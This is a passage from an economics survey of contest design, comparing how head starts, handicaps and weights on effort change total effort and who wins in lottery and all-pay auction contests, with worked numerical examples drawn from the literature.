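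In Konrad's model the two sides value the prize equally, so Li and Yu's rule prescribes a difference of zero, and any head start lowers total effort. If the prize is worth 10 to each side and the incumbent has a head start of 4, they spend 6 between them in an all-pay auction, compared with 10 with no head start. The incumbent's payoff is 4 and the rival's is zero. With a head start of 10 or more, the rival does not compete.

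Konrad mainly studies what happens before the contest, when the incumbent decides how much to invest in making the prize larger. A dictator, for example, can build roads and schools that make the country more profitable to rule. Suppose the dictator's head start is 4. If the country is worth no more than 4, nobody challenges, and the dictator keeps everything it yields. If it is worth 10, rivals appear, and all the value above 4 is used up in fighting, so the dictator is again left with 4. The dictator therefore stops investing when the country is worth 4, even if further investment would have been profitable without rivals. The threat of a challenge keeps the country poor even though nobody fights over it.

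So better investment opportunities can reduce investment. If each road adds more to the value of the country, the dictator reaches 4 with fewer roads and stops sooner. A larger head start increases investment, because the dictator can build more before anyone finds the country worth fighting for. Konrad compares Saudi Arabia, where a long-established monarchy spent oil money heavily on infrastructure and education, with Nigeria, where coups were frequent and oil money produced little infrastructure. Konrad acknowledges that this comparison is only suggestive. The two countries differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of a ruler's head start.

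The argument does show that the effort curve leaves out a drawback of removing a head start. The curve takes the valuations as given, but contestants can sometimes change the prize. If a designer removes an incumbent's head start to make the contestants compete harder, the incumbent might stop making the prize worth winning.

### When one contestant moves first

So far the contestants have chosen their efforts without seeing each other's. Konrad also considers what happens if one has to commit first. An incumbent who moves first spends just enough to keep the rival out. A rival who has to move first against an incumbent with a strong enough advantage spends nothing, because the incumbent would beat any amount worth spending.

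The same reasoning applies to the favorite, who values the prize at 10, and the underdog, who values it at 6. Suppose the favorite moves first, the underdog has a head start of *d*, and the second mover wins ties. The underdog will match the favorite if that takes effort of 6 or less, so the favorite must exert slightly more than 6 + *d* to win. It is willing to do this while *d* is below 4. Total effort is therefore about 6 without a head start and almost 10 with a head start just under 4, which is more than any head start can achieve when the contestants move together. With a head start of 4 or more, the favorite would have to exert more than 10, so it gives up, and the underdog wins with no effort. The difference between the valuations is still the critical head start, but a designer who exceeds it now gets no effort from either contestant.

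If the underdog moves first, the favorite will match its score as long as this takes no more than 10 units of effort. With a head start *d* below 4, the underdog would have to spend more than 6 to win, so it spends nothing and the favorite spends *d* to match the head start, making total effort *d*. With a head start slightly above 4, the underdog spends nearly 6 and wins. Each additional point of head start then lets it spend one unit less. The highest total effort is just under 6, all of it from the underdog.

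Moving second is itself an advantage, and between equals it can leave the first mover with no reason to compete. If both contestants value the prize at 10, the second mover will match any effort up to 10, so the first mover stays out and the second wins with no effort. If the first mover has a head start of 1, it can keep the second mover out with an effort just over 9, because drawing level would take the second mover more than 10. Total effort rises from zero to about 9. If the two moved simultaneously, giving one of them the same head start would lower total effort from 10 to 9.

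*Sequential All-Pay Auctions with Head Starts* (Segev and Sela, 2011) examines this case when each contestant's ability is private. Its "head start" requires the second mover to reach some multiple of the first mover's effort, which this report calls a handicap on the second mover. In the paper's worked example, both contestants' abilities lie between 0 and 1, and low abilities are more common than high ones. Total effort roughly doubles, from 0.082 without favoritism to a maximum of 0.165 when the second mover needs 2.54 times the first mover's effort to win.

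As the multiple grows, the first mover initially works harder because each unit of its effort deters more rivals, and a second mover who still wants to win has to work harder too. Past a certain point, however, an able first mover can choose an effort that no rival would find worth matching. Raising the multiple further then only lets that first mover win with less effort.

Favoritism can even produce effort where there would otherwise be none. If every ability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a first mover without favoritism never makes any effort, because effort always costs more than the improved chance of winning is worth, and so neither contestant spends anything. If the second mover has to double the first mover's effort to win, half of all first movers spend 0.5 and win, so average total effort is 0.25.

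Segev and Sela's general theorem is narrower than these examples. It guarantees more total effort only when the first mover's advantage is small and abilities follow certain distributions. With more than two contestants in sequence, favoring the early ones may also lead later ones to withdraw. Segev and Sela chose a multiple for convenience and do not claim that it is the best way to favor the first mover.

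## Handicaps: why full leveling is not always best

In a lottery contest, free tickets fail because the underdog then buys fewer of its own. A weight on the underdog's effort avoids this problem because it multiplies only the tickets the underdog buys. With two contestants, the best weight offsets the difference in valuations and gives each an even chance. With three or more unequal contestants, the best weights usually leave the chances unequal, and in some contests they favor the stronger contestants.

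### Two contestants

Suppose a contestant in a lottery raises its effort by 1%. Its score also rises by 1%, whatever weight the designer has put on its effort. If its chance of winning is *p*, that chance goes up by *p*(1 − *p*) percentage points. The contestant therefore gains 1% of *p*(1 − *p*) times its valuation and pays 1% of its effort. In equilibrium the two must balance, so

effort = *p*(1 − *p*) × valuation.

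The weights don't appear in this equation, so they change effort only by changing each contestant's chance of winning. A contestant works hardest when that chance is one half.

With two contestants, *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, because one's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. For valuations of 10 and 6, total effort is therefore 16*p*(1 − *p*), and the favorite exerts 5/3 times as much effort as the underdog. If the designer multiplies the underdog's effort by *w*, the scores are in the ratio 10 to 6*w*, so the favorite wins with probability 10/(10 + 6*w*) and total effort is 960*w*/(10 + 6*w*)². Without favoritism, *w* is 1 and the total is 3.75. The total peaks at 4 when *w* is 5/3, which gives each contestant an even chance. The favorite then exerts effort of 2.5 and the underdog 1.5, as each would against an equal.

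The same weight has a much larger effect in an all-pay auction. The underdog will spend at most 6, but with a weight of 5/3 its score can reach 10, which is the most the favorite will spend. In equilibrium the favorite picks any effort between 0 and 10 with equal likelihood, and the underdog any effort between 0 and 6. A favorite who spends *x* wins with probability *x*/10, so its expected payoff is always zero, as is the underdog's. On average the favorite spends 5 and the underdog 3, for a total of 8, which is the average of their valuations.

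| Weight on the underdog's effort | Favorite's chance in the lottery | Total effort, lottery | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 3.75 | 4.80 |
| 1.33 | 55.6% | 3.95 | 6.40 |
| 1.67 | 50% | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 3.97 | 6.67 |
| 2.78 | 37.5% | 3.75 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 29.4% | 3.32 | 3.33 |

In both contests, any weight between 1 and about 2.78 produces more total effort than no favoritism. Setting the weight at 2 instead of 5/3 reduces total effort by less than 1% in the lottery but by 17% in the all-pay auction.

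The best handicap in the all-pay auction produces less effort than the best head start, which gave 8.8. Both leave the contestants with no surplus, so total effort equals the prize's average value to the winner. The favorite wins 70% of the time with the head start and half the time with the handicap, so under the handicap the prize goes more often to the contestant who values it less. Franke and colleagues prove that the best head starts produce more total effort than the best handicaps in every all-pay auction where the two highest valuations differ.

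### A third contestant

Without favoritism, an additional contestant who values the prize at 3 would stay out of the lottery, and total effort would remain at 3.75. *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2013) shows that the weights that maximize total effort always draw in at least three contestants, however unequal they are, and don't equalize their chances unless the contestants are identical.

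The best weights have a simple formula. Let *k* be the number of contestants who make an effort under them, and let *R* be the sum of 1/valuation over those contestants. Each one's weight is then proportional to

1 / (valuation + (*k* − 2)/*R*).

With two contestants, the second term is zero and the weights fully offset the valuations. With valuations of 10, 6 and 3, *R* is 0.6 and the second term is 1.67, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1.52 : 2.5. Equal chances would require 1 : 1.67 : 3.33. Each cell below shows a contestant's chance of winning and its effort.

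| Valuation | No favoritism | Equal chances | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5%, 2.34 | 33.3%, 2.22 | 41.7%, 2.43 |
| 6 | 37.5%, 1.41 | 33.3%, 1.33 | 36.1%, 1.38 |
| 3 | 0%, 0 | 33.3%, 0.67 | 22.2%, 0.52 |
| Total effort | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.33 |

Most of the gain compared with no favoritism comes from the new entrant. The contestant at 6 works slightly less than before, even though each unit of its effort now counts 1.52 times as much as the favorite's.

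Including the weakest of the three contestants raises total effort. If the other two each have a 50% chance of winning, they exert a combined effort of 4. Small changes in the chance of winning barely affect effort near 50%, so taking half a percentage point from each of them lowers their combined effort by only 0.0004. Giving that one percentage point to the weakest contestant makes it exert about 0.03.

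But the designer should stop well before the chances are equal. A small increase in a contestant's chance of winning, *p*, raises its effort at the rate of valuation × (1 − 2*p*). When everyone has a one-in-three chance, that rate is 3.33 for the favorite and 1 for the weakest contestant. Moving one percentage point from the weakest to the favorite adds about 0.033 to the favorite's effort and removes only 0.01 from the weakest contestant's. The designer gains from such moves until everyone has the same rate, which is 1.67 here.

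That figure also determines who else is worth including. Giving a new contestant its first small chance of winning raises effort at a rate equal to its valuation, while taking that chance from the others lowers effort at a rate of 1.67. So a fourth contestant should get a weight large enough to bring it in if it values the prize at 2, but not if it values the prize at 1.

A designer who insists on equal chances loses 0.11 in this example, or under 3%, and the formula implies that with three contestants the loss is always less than a ninth. Someone who wants equal chances for fairness could reasonably accept that. The loss can be much larger with more contestants. If one contestant values the prize at 10 and nine others each value it at 1, equal chances produce a total of 1.71, while the best weights produce 2.99 and let the favorite win 46% of the time.

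### Choosing the chances first

The lottery is unusually easy to solve. Most contests with three or more unequal contestants have no formula for the equilibrium efforts, so a designer can't work out the effect of every set of weights and pick the best. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, get around this by solving the problem in reverse.

Fu and Wu allow extra effort to become less productive or more costly as a contestant works harder. They show that the designer can ignore head starts, because replacing them with suitable weights can keep each contestant's chance of winning unchanged while inducing more effort. Without head starts, each contestant's effort depends only on its own valuation and its own chance of winning, *p*, and always rises with *p*(1 − *p*) × valuation. The designer can therefore find the division of chances that produces the most effort,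 then calculate the weights that bring it about. They prove that such weights exist for any division.

For two contestants, their method confirms that even chances maximize total effort, whatever the exact relation between effort and output. For a larger field, it confirms that at least three contestants should be active, and it shows that none should have more than a 50% chance of winning. A contestant with a 60% chance works exactly as hard as it would with a 40% chance, so the designer can take away 20 percentage points without reducing its effort and use them to motivate another contestant.

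A designer who can weight contestants' efforts should exclude only the weakest, if anyone. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found in 1993 that the designer of an all-pay auction may want to exclude the strongest contestant, but their designer could not weight anyone's effort. With valuations of 20, 6 and 5, for example, excluding the favorite raises total effort in the unweighted auction from 3.9 to 4.58. A designer who can set weights should instead keep the favorite and handicap it, which raises total effort to 13.

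### When the strongest should win least often

In the three-person example, the favorite still wins most often under the best weights. Fu and Wu show that stronger contestants remain more likely to win under the best weights if a better chance of winning motivates them more than it motivates weaker ones. This condition holds in lottery contests, where effort at any given chance of winning is proportional to how much a contestant values the prize, but it can fail in other contests.

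Fu and Wu construct a family of contests that differ in how quickly effort levels off as the incentive to work grows. Each has ten contestants, with valuations from 2.9 down to 2.0. When effort levels off quickly, the strong contestants are already close to the most they would exert, so total effort is highest when the weak are more likely to win, with 11.0% for the weakest contestant and 9.2% for the strongest. When effort levels off less quickly, the fourth-strongest contestant should win most often, at 13.4%, and the weakest only 3.0% of the time. When effort doesn't level off at all over the relevant range, the usual order returns, with 16.7% for the strongest and 1.7% for the weakest.

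These examples prove that no general rule relates the best chances to strength. Fu and Wu chose the relation between effort and output to produce the reversals, so the examples don't show how common reversals are.

### Why noise can favor the strong

A designer can want the favorite to win most often and still handicap it, as in the lottery with valuations of 10, 6 and 3. Whether the weights should favor weak or strong contestants depends partly on how noisy the contest is. When the Tullock exponent *r* is below 1, the outcome depends more on luck than it does in the lottery.

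Raising effort by 1% now raises the score by about *r*%, so effort equals *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) × valuation. Since *r* multiplies everyone's effort equally, it doesn't affect which chances are best. With valuations of 10, 6 and 3, the best chances are still 41.7%, 36.1% and 22.2%, but the weights needed to produce them change.

| Exponent *r* | Weight at valuation 10 | Weight at valuation 6 | Weight at valuation 3 | Total effort |
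|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.52 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

(These weights multiply effort after it has been raised to the power *r*. Weights applied to effort itself would differ in size but not in order.)

The weakest contestant gets the largest weight when *r* is above about 0.49, the middle one when *r* is between about 0.25 and 0.49, and the strongest when *r* is below about 0.25. At *r* = 0.2, luck already evens out the contestants' chances more than the designer would like. Without weights, the three would win about 38%, 34% and 29% of the time, so the designer has to help the strongest contestant to bring these chances back to the best levels.

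This is an exception to the usual advice, but it makes little difference in this example. At *r* = 0.2, the best weights raise total effort by less than 1% compared with no favoritism. A designer who knew only roughly how noisy the contest was would do better not to favor anyone.

The exception can arise with much less noise when there are many similar contestants. Fu and Wu calculate the best weights for ten contestants who value the prize at between 2.0 and 2.9. At *r* = 1, the weakest should get the largest weight. At *r* = 0.9, the largest weight should go to the seventh-strongest, who values the prize at 2.3. At *r* = 0.4, it should go to the strongest, who gets more than three times the weight of the weakest.

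For the same ten contestants, full leveling can also be worse than doing nothing. In the ordinary lottery, where *r* is 1, their total effort is 2.22 without favoritism, 2.21 with equal chances and 2.26 with the best weights. The three weakest stay out of the unweighted contest, and the designer gains a little by bringing them in. But giving them the same chance as everyone else reduces the stronger contestants' effort by more than the weakest add.

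Fu and Wu suggest that their result may help explain some sports rules. Soccer results are harder to predict than those of other major sports, and European soccer bars clubs from spending more than they earn, a rule that critics say entrenches the rich clubs. Basketball results are more predictable, and the National Basketball Association helps weaker teams with a draft lottery and a salary cap. The pattern fits the theory, but two sports are weak evidence, and leagues have many other reasons for their financial rules. The comparison also works only if the contest is the whole league season, because a single match has only two teams, and with two contestants the best weights favor the weaker one at every noise level Fu and Wu consider.

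### Lotteries against all-pay auctions

With two contestants and no favoritism, the lottery produces more effort than the all-pay auction only if the favorite's valuation is more than 2.41 times the underdog's. In *Lottery versus all-pay auction contests*, Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2014) prove that when the designer can choose the best weights for each contest, the all-pay auction always produces more effort, however far apart the valuations are.

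With valuations of 10, 6 and 3, the best weights produce a total effort of 8 in the all-pay auction and 4.33 in the lottery. In the all-pay auction, those weights make the two strongest contestants compete as equals and leave the third out. These two already spend everything the prize is worth to them, and including the third would take some of their chance of winning and give it to someone who values the prize less. In the lottery, the active contestants keep part of the prize's value as surplus, so a new entrant can still add effort. The difference between the two contests shrinks when there are many equally strong contestants. Ten who each value the prize at 10 spend 9 in total in the lottery and 10 in the all-pay auction, and neither contest needs weights.

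Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an all-pay auction can never beat the best lottery. The results are compatible because Franke and colleagues keep the exponent at 1, while Epstein and colleagues let the designer choose it. Epstein and colleagues also consider only two contestants. For any exponent *r* up to 2, the best weight on the underdog's effort is still 5/3, provided the designer applies it before raising effort to that power. Each contestant then wins half the time and exerts *r*/4 of its valuation, so total effort is 4*r*. At *r* = 2 that is 8, the same as in the best-weighted all-pay auction. In the lottery, though, the contestants exert 5 and 3 for certain instead of only on average, which a designer who dislikes uncertainty would prefer.

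With an exponent of exactly 2, however, each contestant's payoff is zero, so if the weight is even slightly wrong, the contestant with the worse chance would rather exert no effort than the amount given by the formula. An exponent of 1.8 gives a total of 7.2 and keeps both contestants competing as long as neither one's chance of winning exceeds about 56%.

Choosing the exponent also helps a designer who must treat everyone alike. Epstein and colleagues prove that when two contestants have different valuations, there is always an unweighted contest with an exponent below 2 that produces more total effort than the unweighted all-pay auction. For valuations of 10 and 6, the best exponent is about 1.47. The favorite then exerts 3.20 and the underdog 1.92, for a total of 5.13, compared with 4.8 in the all-pay auction and 3.75 in the lottery. At that exponent, the underdog just breaks even. With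 a higher exponent, effort would decide the outcome more reliably and the underdog would sometimes stay out, as it does 40% of the time in the all-pay auction. The favorite would then have less reason to work.

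## Combining head starts and handicaps, and designing with hidden strengths

When the favorite values the prize at 10 and the underdog values it at 6, the best handicap in an all-pay auction produces total effort of 8, and the best head start produces 8.8. A designer who uses both can reach 10, the most that any rule can produce, but must know exactly how much the favorite values the prize. When valuations are private, combining the tools still helps, but the designer can't capture the prize's full value, and it is harder to say who should get the handicap.

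### Getting the full 10 in an all-pay auction

A head start above 4 is too large on its own, because the underdog can then guarantee a win with less effort than the prize is worth to it. The designer can prevent this by also lowering the weight on the underdog's effort. Suppose the head start is *d* and the weight is (10 − *d*)/6, so that an underdog who exerts effort of 6 reaches a score of 10. In equilibrium, the favorite picks any effort between *d* and 10 with equal likelihood. The underdog stays out with probability *d*/10 and otherwise picks any effort between 0 and 6 with equal likelihood. Neither has any expected surplus, and total effort averages 8 + 0.2*d*.

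At *d* = 0 this is the best handicap, and at *d* = 4, where the weight is 1, it is the best head start. Beyond 4 the weight falls below 1, so the underdog has both a head start and a handicap. At *d* = 9.5, each unit of the underdog's effort adds 0.083 to its score, the underdog stays out 95% of the time, and total effort is 9.9. Total effort rises with *d* because the prize goes more often to the favorite, who is willing to exert more effort for it.

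At *d* = 10, the underdog's effort doesn't count, and its score is fixed at 10. Franke and colleagues compare this to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The favorite wins the prize if it spends 10, its full valuation, and gets nothing if it spends less. The offer works only if the favorite wins ties. If a coin toss decided ties, spending 10 would give the favorite only an even chance at a prize worth 10, so it would rather spend nothing. A designer who can't choose the tie-breaking rule can set *d* at 9.5 or 9.9 instead, because the two scores then almost never tie.

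This hardly looks like a competition, as Franke and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that a minimum bid or an entry fee close to 10 would have the same effect, even in a lottery contest. The design is also fragile, because demanding 10 produces no effort if the favorite's valuation turns out to be 9.9. A cautious designer can leave a margin by demanding 9, which would still produce more effort than the best head start alone.

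### Why head starts add nothing in a lottery

In the lottery contest, a designer who has chosen the best weights never gains by adding head starts. Franke and colleagues prove this by showing how to replace any head start with effort. If a contestant has a head start and also exerts effort, the designer can remove the head start and leave the weight alone, and the contestant will earn the missing tickets itself. If a contestant relies entirely on its head start, the designer can remove the head start and set the weight on effort so that the contestant chooses to earn the same number of tickets. Everyone's score and chance of winning stay the same, but contestants now exert effort for tickets that the designer used to give away.

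Suppose the favorite values the prize at 10 and the underdog at 3, and the underdog has a head start of 2.5. The favorite spends 2.5 and the underdog spends nothing. If the designer replaces the head start with a weight of 3.33 on the underdog's spending, the underdog spends 0.75, which earns it 2.5 tickets. The favorite faces as many tickets as before, so it still spends 2.5, and total effort rises from 2.5 to 3.25.

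The result also holds for any scoring rule under which later units of effort never count for more than earlier ones. If later units can count for more, the designer can make the lottery behave almost like an all-pay auction and get close to 10.

| Best use of each tool | Lottery, 10 and 6 | All-pay auction, 10 and 6 | Lottery, 10 and 3 | All-pay auction, 10 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favoritism | 3.75 | 4.80 | 2.31 | 1.95 |
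| Head start | 3.75 | 8.80 | 2.50 | 8.95 |
| Handicap | 4.00 | 8.00 | 3.25 | 6.50 |
| Both | 4.00 | 10.00 | 3.25 | 10.00 |

In the lottery with valuations of 10 and 6, the best head start is none at all. Without favoritism, either the lottery or the all-pay auction can produce more effort. Franke and colleagues prove that with favoritism the ranking is always the same, provided that the two highest valuations differ. The all-pay auction produces the most effort with both tools, less with head starts alone, and less still with handicaps alone, but even then it produces more than the lottery can with either tool or both.

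### Private valuations

Kirkegaard studies an all-pay auction between two contestants. Each knows how much they value the prize, while their rival and the designer know only how likely each possible valuation is. The favorite is the contestant who is likely to value the prize more, though the underdog may sometimes want it more.

In the simplest version, the favorite's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the underdog's anything from 0 to 6. Without favoritism, Kirkegaard's equations imply that a favorite with valuation *v* exerts the same effort as an underdog with valuation 6 × (*v*/10)^0.6. For example, a favorite with valuation 5 ties with an underdog at 3.96 and beats any underdog below that. Average total effort is 2.47, with 1.44 from the favorite and 1.02 from the underdog.

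Now suppose the underdog gets a head start of 2. A favorite whose valuation is below about 3.7 no longer finds it worth competing. An underdog whose valuation is below about 3.3 exerts no effort and wins only if the favorite stays out. Above these cutoffs, the head start doesn't change which valuations tie, so a favorite at 5 still ties with an underdog at 3.96. The head start therefore changes the winner only when the favorite's valuation is low.

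It does change both contestants' effort. Every favorite who still competes puts in 1.25 more than before, and every underdog who still makes an effort puts in 0.75 less. On average, the favorite's effort rises to 2.13 and the underdog's falls to 0.57, for a total of 2.70. With known valuations, by contrast, a head start of this size didn't reduce the underdog's effort.

A handicap changes who wins throughout the range of valuations. If the designer weights the underdog's effort by 5/3, a favorite at 5 ties with an underdog at 3, and the underdog wins more often at every valuation below its maximum.

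### Who should win, from the designer's point of view

To find the best design, Kirkegaard uses a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson. A designer who lets a favorite whose valuation is 1 win with little effort must also leave some surplus to a favorite whose valuation is 9, who could win with the same effort by behaving as if its valuation were 1. Myerson's "virtual valuation" is a contestant's valuation minus a deduction for this surplus. Expected total effort equals the winner's average virtual valuation.

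In the example, the deduction is the gap between a contestant's valuation and the highest valuation it could have had. A favorite with valuation *v* therefore counts for 2*v* − 10, and an underdog with valuation *v* counts for 2*v* − 6. The designer wants the underdog to win whenever its valuation is less than 2 below the favorite's, which would produce total effort of 2.80.

The ordinary all-pay auction departs from this ideal in two ways. A favorite with a valuation of 1 beats any underdog with a valuation below 1.5, although the designer would prefer every underdog to win. A favorite with a valuation of 9 loses to underdogs with valuations above 5.6, although the designer would prefer the favorite to beat them all. Underdogs with low valuations bid less than the designer would like, and those with high valuations bid enough to win too often.

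A head start for the underdog corrects the results at low valuations without changing the others. Kirkegaard proves that if the underdog is more likely than the favorite to have a valuation near zero, a small head start always raises total effort, whatever handicap is already in place.

Handicapping the favorite makes the underdog win more often at every valuation, which helps at low valuations and hurts at high ones. Clark and Riis found in 2000 that the benefit outweighs the harm when all valuations in each range are equally likely. Kirkegaard shows that this doesn't hold in general. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the underdog doesn't want the prize. Otherwise, its valuation, like the favorite's, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The favorite bids low in the hope of facing no competition, so an interested underdog can beat a favorite who values the prize more. The best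 handicap halves the weight on the underdog's effort. Total effort then rises from 1.50 to 1.67, and the prize always goes to the contestant who values it more.

### A head start and a handicap for the same contestant

The designer can use each tool for a separate purpose. Once a head start has corrected the results at low valuations, the designer has less reason to handicap the favorite, and Kirkegaard notes that doing so is still as harmful at high valuations as before. If the contestants are far enough apart, the designer does better to handicap the underdog, so that the underdog stops beating favorites with high valuations.

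When every valuation in each range is equally likely, Kirkegaard finds that the best combination handicaps the favorite if its highest possible valuation is twice the underdog's. At three times, it handicaps the underdog. At five times, the underdog's effort should count for nothing. The same formulas give these totals for a favorite with a valuation of up to 10:

| Design | Underdog's valuation up to 6 | Underdog's valuation up to 3 |
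|---|---|---|
| No favoritism | 2.47 | 1.44 |
| Best handicap | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Best head start | 2.70 | 2.48 |
| Best combination | 2.73 | 2.50 |
| Best possible rule that always awards the prize | 2.80 | 2.58 |

When the underdog's valuation can be as high as 6, the best combination is a head start of about 1.1 and a weight of about 1.5 on the underdog's effort. When it can only be as high as 3, the best combination is a head start of 5 and a weight of zero. The favorite then again faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which it can win the prize with an effort of 5. It accepts if its valuation is above 5, which happens half the time, and otherwise the underdog wins without any effort. A monopolist would also charge 5 to a customer whose willingness to pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

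In both columns, the head start alone comes within about 1% of the best combination of head start and handicap. It is striking that the best design gives the weaker contestant both, but in this example the handicap adds little. In the published version of the model, Kirkegaard reports that the designer can sometimes use favoritism to get more effort and also leave both contestants better off on average.

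The Canadian research council's grant rule combines the tools in this way by giving the established scholar both a head start and a handicap. Kirkegaard suggests that a grant may be worth much more early in a career. The established scholar would then be the underdog despite having the better record, and the rule would match what the theory recommends for a wide gap. If newcomers value grants only slightly more, the theory still recommends a head start for the established scholar, but it may recommend handicapping the newcomer rather than the established scholar. The argument also treats research records as fixed, but real applicants can delay applying for a year to improve theirs.

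### More rivals and less information

With two contestants, an underdog who gets a head start exerts less effort, but Kirkegaard shows that with more contestants the underdog may exert more. Suppose two strong contestants value the prize at up to 1, with high valuations more likely, and a weak contestant values it at up to 0.6. Without help, the weak contestant stays out. With a head start of 0.9, a weak contestant who values the prize at 0.6 would win 87% of the time with no effort, but could guarantee a win with an effort of 0.07. It will therefore compete at least some of the time.

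A designer needs much less information to use a small head start than to use a handicap. For the head start, it's enough to know which contestant is more likely to have a very low valuation, while deciding whom to handicap may require knowing the whole range of likely valuations. But finding the best level for either one takes that same detailed knowledge.

These findings come from the all-pay auction and may not carry over to noisy contests. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) explains that private information is hard to analyze in the lottery contest even when contestants differ in only one respect.

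### When the designer sees only performance

A designer can multiply a contestant's effort by a factor only if effort is visible or the designer can change what it achieves. Kirkegaard (2020), in *Microfounded Contest Design*, argues that research on biased lotteries has mostly ignored this. One common justification for the lottery formula is that each unit of effort produces an idea and the best idea wins. All ideas are equally likely to be the best, so a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the ideas. But the designer sees only how good the ideas are and can't add to their number. Making a racehorse carry extra weight changes what its effort achieves, while a golf handicap adjusts a score the player has already produced.

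Kirkegaard therefore lets the designer choose any rule that turns observed performances into a winner. Under the best rule, the designer measures how strongly each performance suggests extra effort, multiplies the result by a constant specific to the contestant, and awards the prize to whoever comes out highest. In the contest of ideas, that score is

constant × (1 + ln *G*),

where *G* is the fraction of the contestant's expected range of performances that falls below the actual one. Suppose one contestant has a constant of 2 and the other a constant of 1. If both perform at their 80th percentile, they score 1.55 and 0.78, and the contestant with the larger constant wins. If both perform at their 20th percentile, they score −1.22 and −0.61, and it loses. The larger constant rewards good performances more and punishes poor ones more, which no set of weights on lottery tickets can do.

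In the extreme case, one contestant gets the prize unless its performance falls below a threshold, in which case the prize goes to a rival that makes no effort. Kirkegaard compares the contestant to an heir apparent who is sure of promotion unless he conspicuously fails. If effort produces ideas at a constant rate, a favorite that values the prize at 10 exerts 3.68 units of effort under this rule, 47% more than the most it would exert in any weighted lottery (2.5). If the underdog values the prize at 3, the favorite alone exerts more effort than both contestants together would under the best lottery weights (3.25). So even with two contestants, the designer may do better by giving them unequal chances.

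This work also limits how useful the comparison between lotteries and all-pay auctions is to a designer. If performance is noisy, the designer usually can't remove the noise by choosing a different rule, and so may not be able to get the 10 available in an all-pay auction.

*Contest Design with Stochastic Performance* (Kirkegaard, 2023) finds that the best designs set minimum standards for eligibility and generally give one group first claim to the prizes if its members perform well enough. Which group wins more often depends on the designer's aims and on how effort affects performance. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) suggests that when a designer can change what effort achieves, equal chances may still be best for two contestants if effort affects their performance in the same way. They are generally not best if effort affects the two differently, as when one product developer's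 work is more erratic than another's.

The best rule also requires a designer who can commit to it. In a research contest where outsiders can't verify an innovation's quality, the designer could announce a threshold and then claim that a good entry had missed it.

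## When the designer wants something other than total effort

A designer who wants the most total effort benefits equally from every contestant's effort, whoever wins. But many designers can use only one contestant's work, or care more about who wins than about how hard anyone tries. They may need a different kind or amount of favoritism, and sometimes they should favor one of two equal contestants.

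### Total effort, the best effort, the winner's effort and the ablest winner

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, give the example of a government that uses research challenges to increase society's total investment in a technology such as clean energy. That government wants total effort, while a firm choosing its next chief executive may care only about the winner's effort. Fu and Wu point out that candidates build managerial skills during the race, but that large firms such as General Electric and Hewlett-Packard often struggle to keep the losers.

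The highest effort matters to an organizer who can use the best entry even if it doesn't win. Deng and colleagues mention that Netflix, which held a contest to improve its recommendation system, did not adopt the prize winner's algorithm. An employer filling a permanent job may mainly want to find the most able candidate. Other designers may want suspense for spectators, as little effort as possible, or safer work.

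In an all-pay auction without favoritism, the contestant who exerts the most effort always wins, so the winner's effort is also the highest. Favoritism separates the two. For valuations of 10 and 6, the equilibria described earlier give these averages:

| All-pay auction | Total effort | Highest effort | Winner's effort | Favorite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favoritism | 4.80 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 70% |
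| Head start of 4 for the underdog | 8.80 | 7.02 | 6.40 | 70% |
| Weight of 5/3 on the underdog's effort | 8.00 | 5.60 | 5.33 | 50% |

Here the head start does at least as well as the weight on every measure. If the designer combines the tools to make the favorite a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the favorite exerts an effort of 10 and always wins, which is the best possible result for all four aims. The aims conflict when the designer lacks a tool or doesn't know the valuations.

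Maximizing total effort and maximizing the winner's effort also conflict in the lottery contest, even when valuations are known. If *p* is the favorite's chance of winning, the winner's expected effort is *p*(1 − *p*) × [10*p* + 6(1 − *p*)]. Total effort is highest when *p* is 50%, but the winner's expected effort is highest when *p* is about 56%, because the favorite's effort is larger and counts only if the favorite wins. A designer who wants to maximize the winner's effort should therefore put a weight of 1.31 on the underdog's effort instead of 1.67. Fu and Wu prove that such a designer should always let the stronger of two unequal contestants win more often. The gain in this example is small, since the winner's expected effort is 2.03 at the best weight and 2.00 with even chances.

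The designer's aim matters more when there is a third contestant who values the prize at 3. The weights that maximize total effort bring this contestant in, and they produce a total of 4.33 but an average of only 1.63 from the winner. Fu and Wu show that a designer who wants the winner's effort should keep only the two strongest contestants, which raises the winner's average to 2.03 and lowers the total to 3.94. A contestant with a small chance of winning makes little effort, and the designer can use that effort only in the rare case that the contestant wins.

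### A head start between equals

*On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions* (Seel and Wasser, 2014) asks whether a designer who values the highest individual effort should give a head start to one of two equal contestants. Each contestant privately knows how much winning is worth to them, and this value is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that is the same for both. If the range is 0 to 10 and there is no head start, a contestant with value *v* exerts effort *v*²/20.

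A head start of *d* makes either contestant give up if their valuation is below √(10*d*). Above that cutoff, the favored contestant exerts *d*/2 less than without the head start, and the other exerts *d*/2 more. These changes cancel, so total effort falls by exactly what contestants below the cutoff would otherwise have exerted. A designer who wants to maximize total effort should therefore not give a head start.

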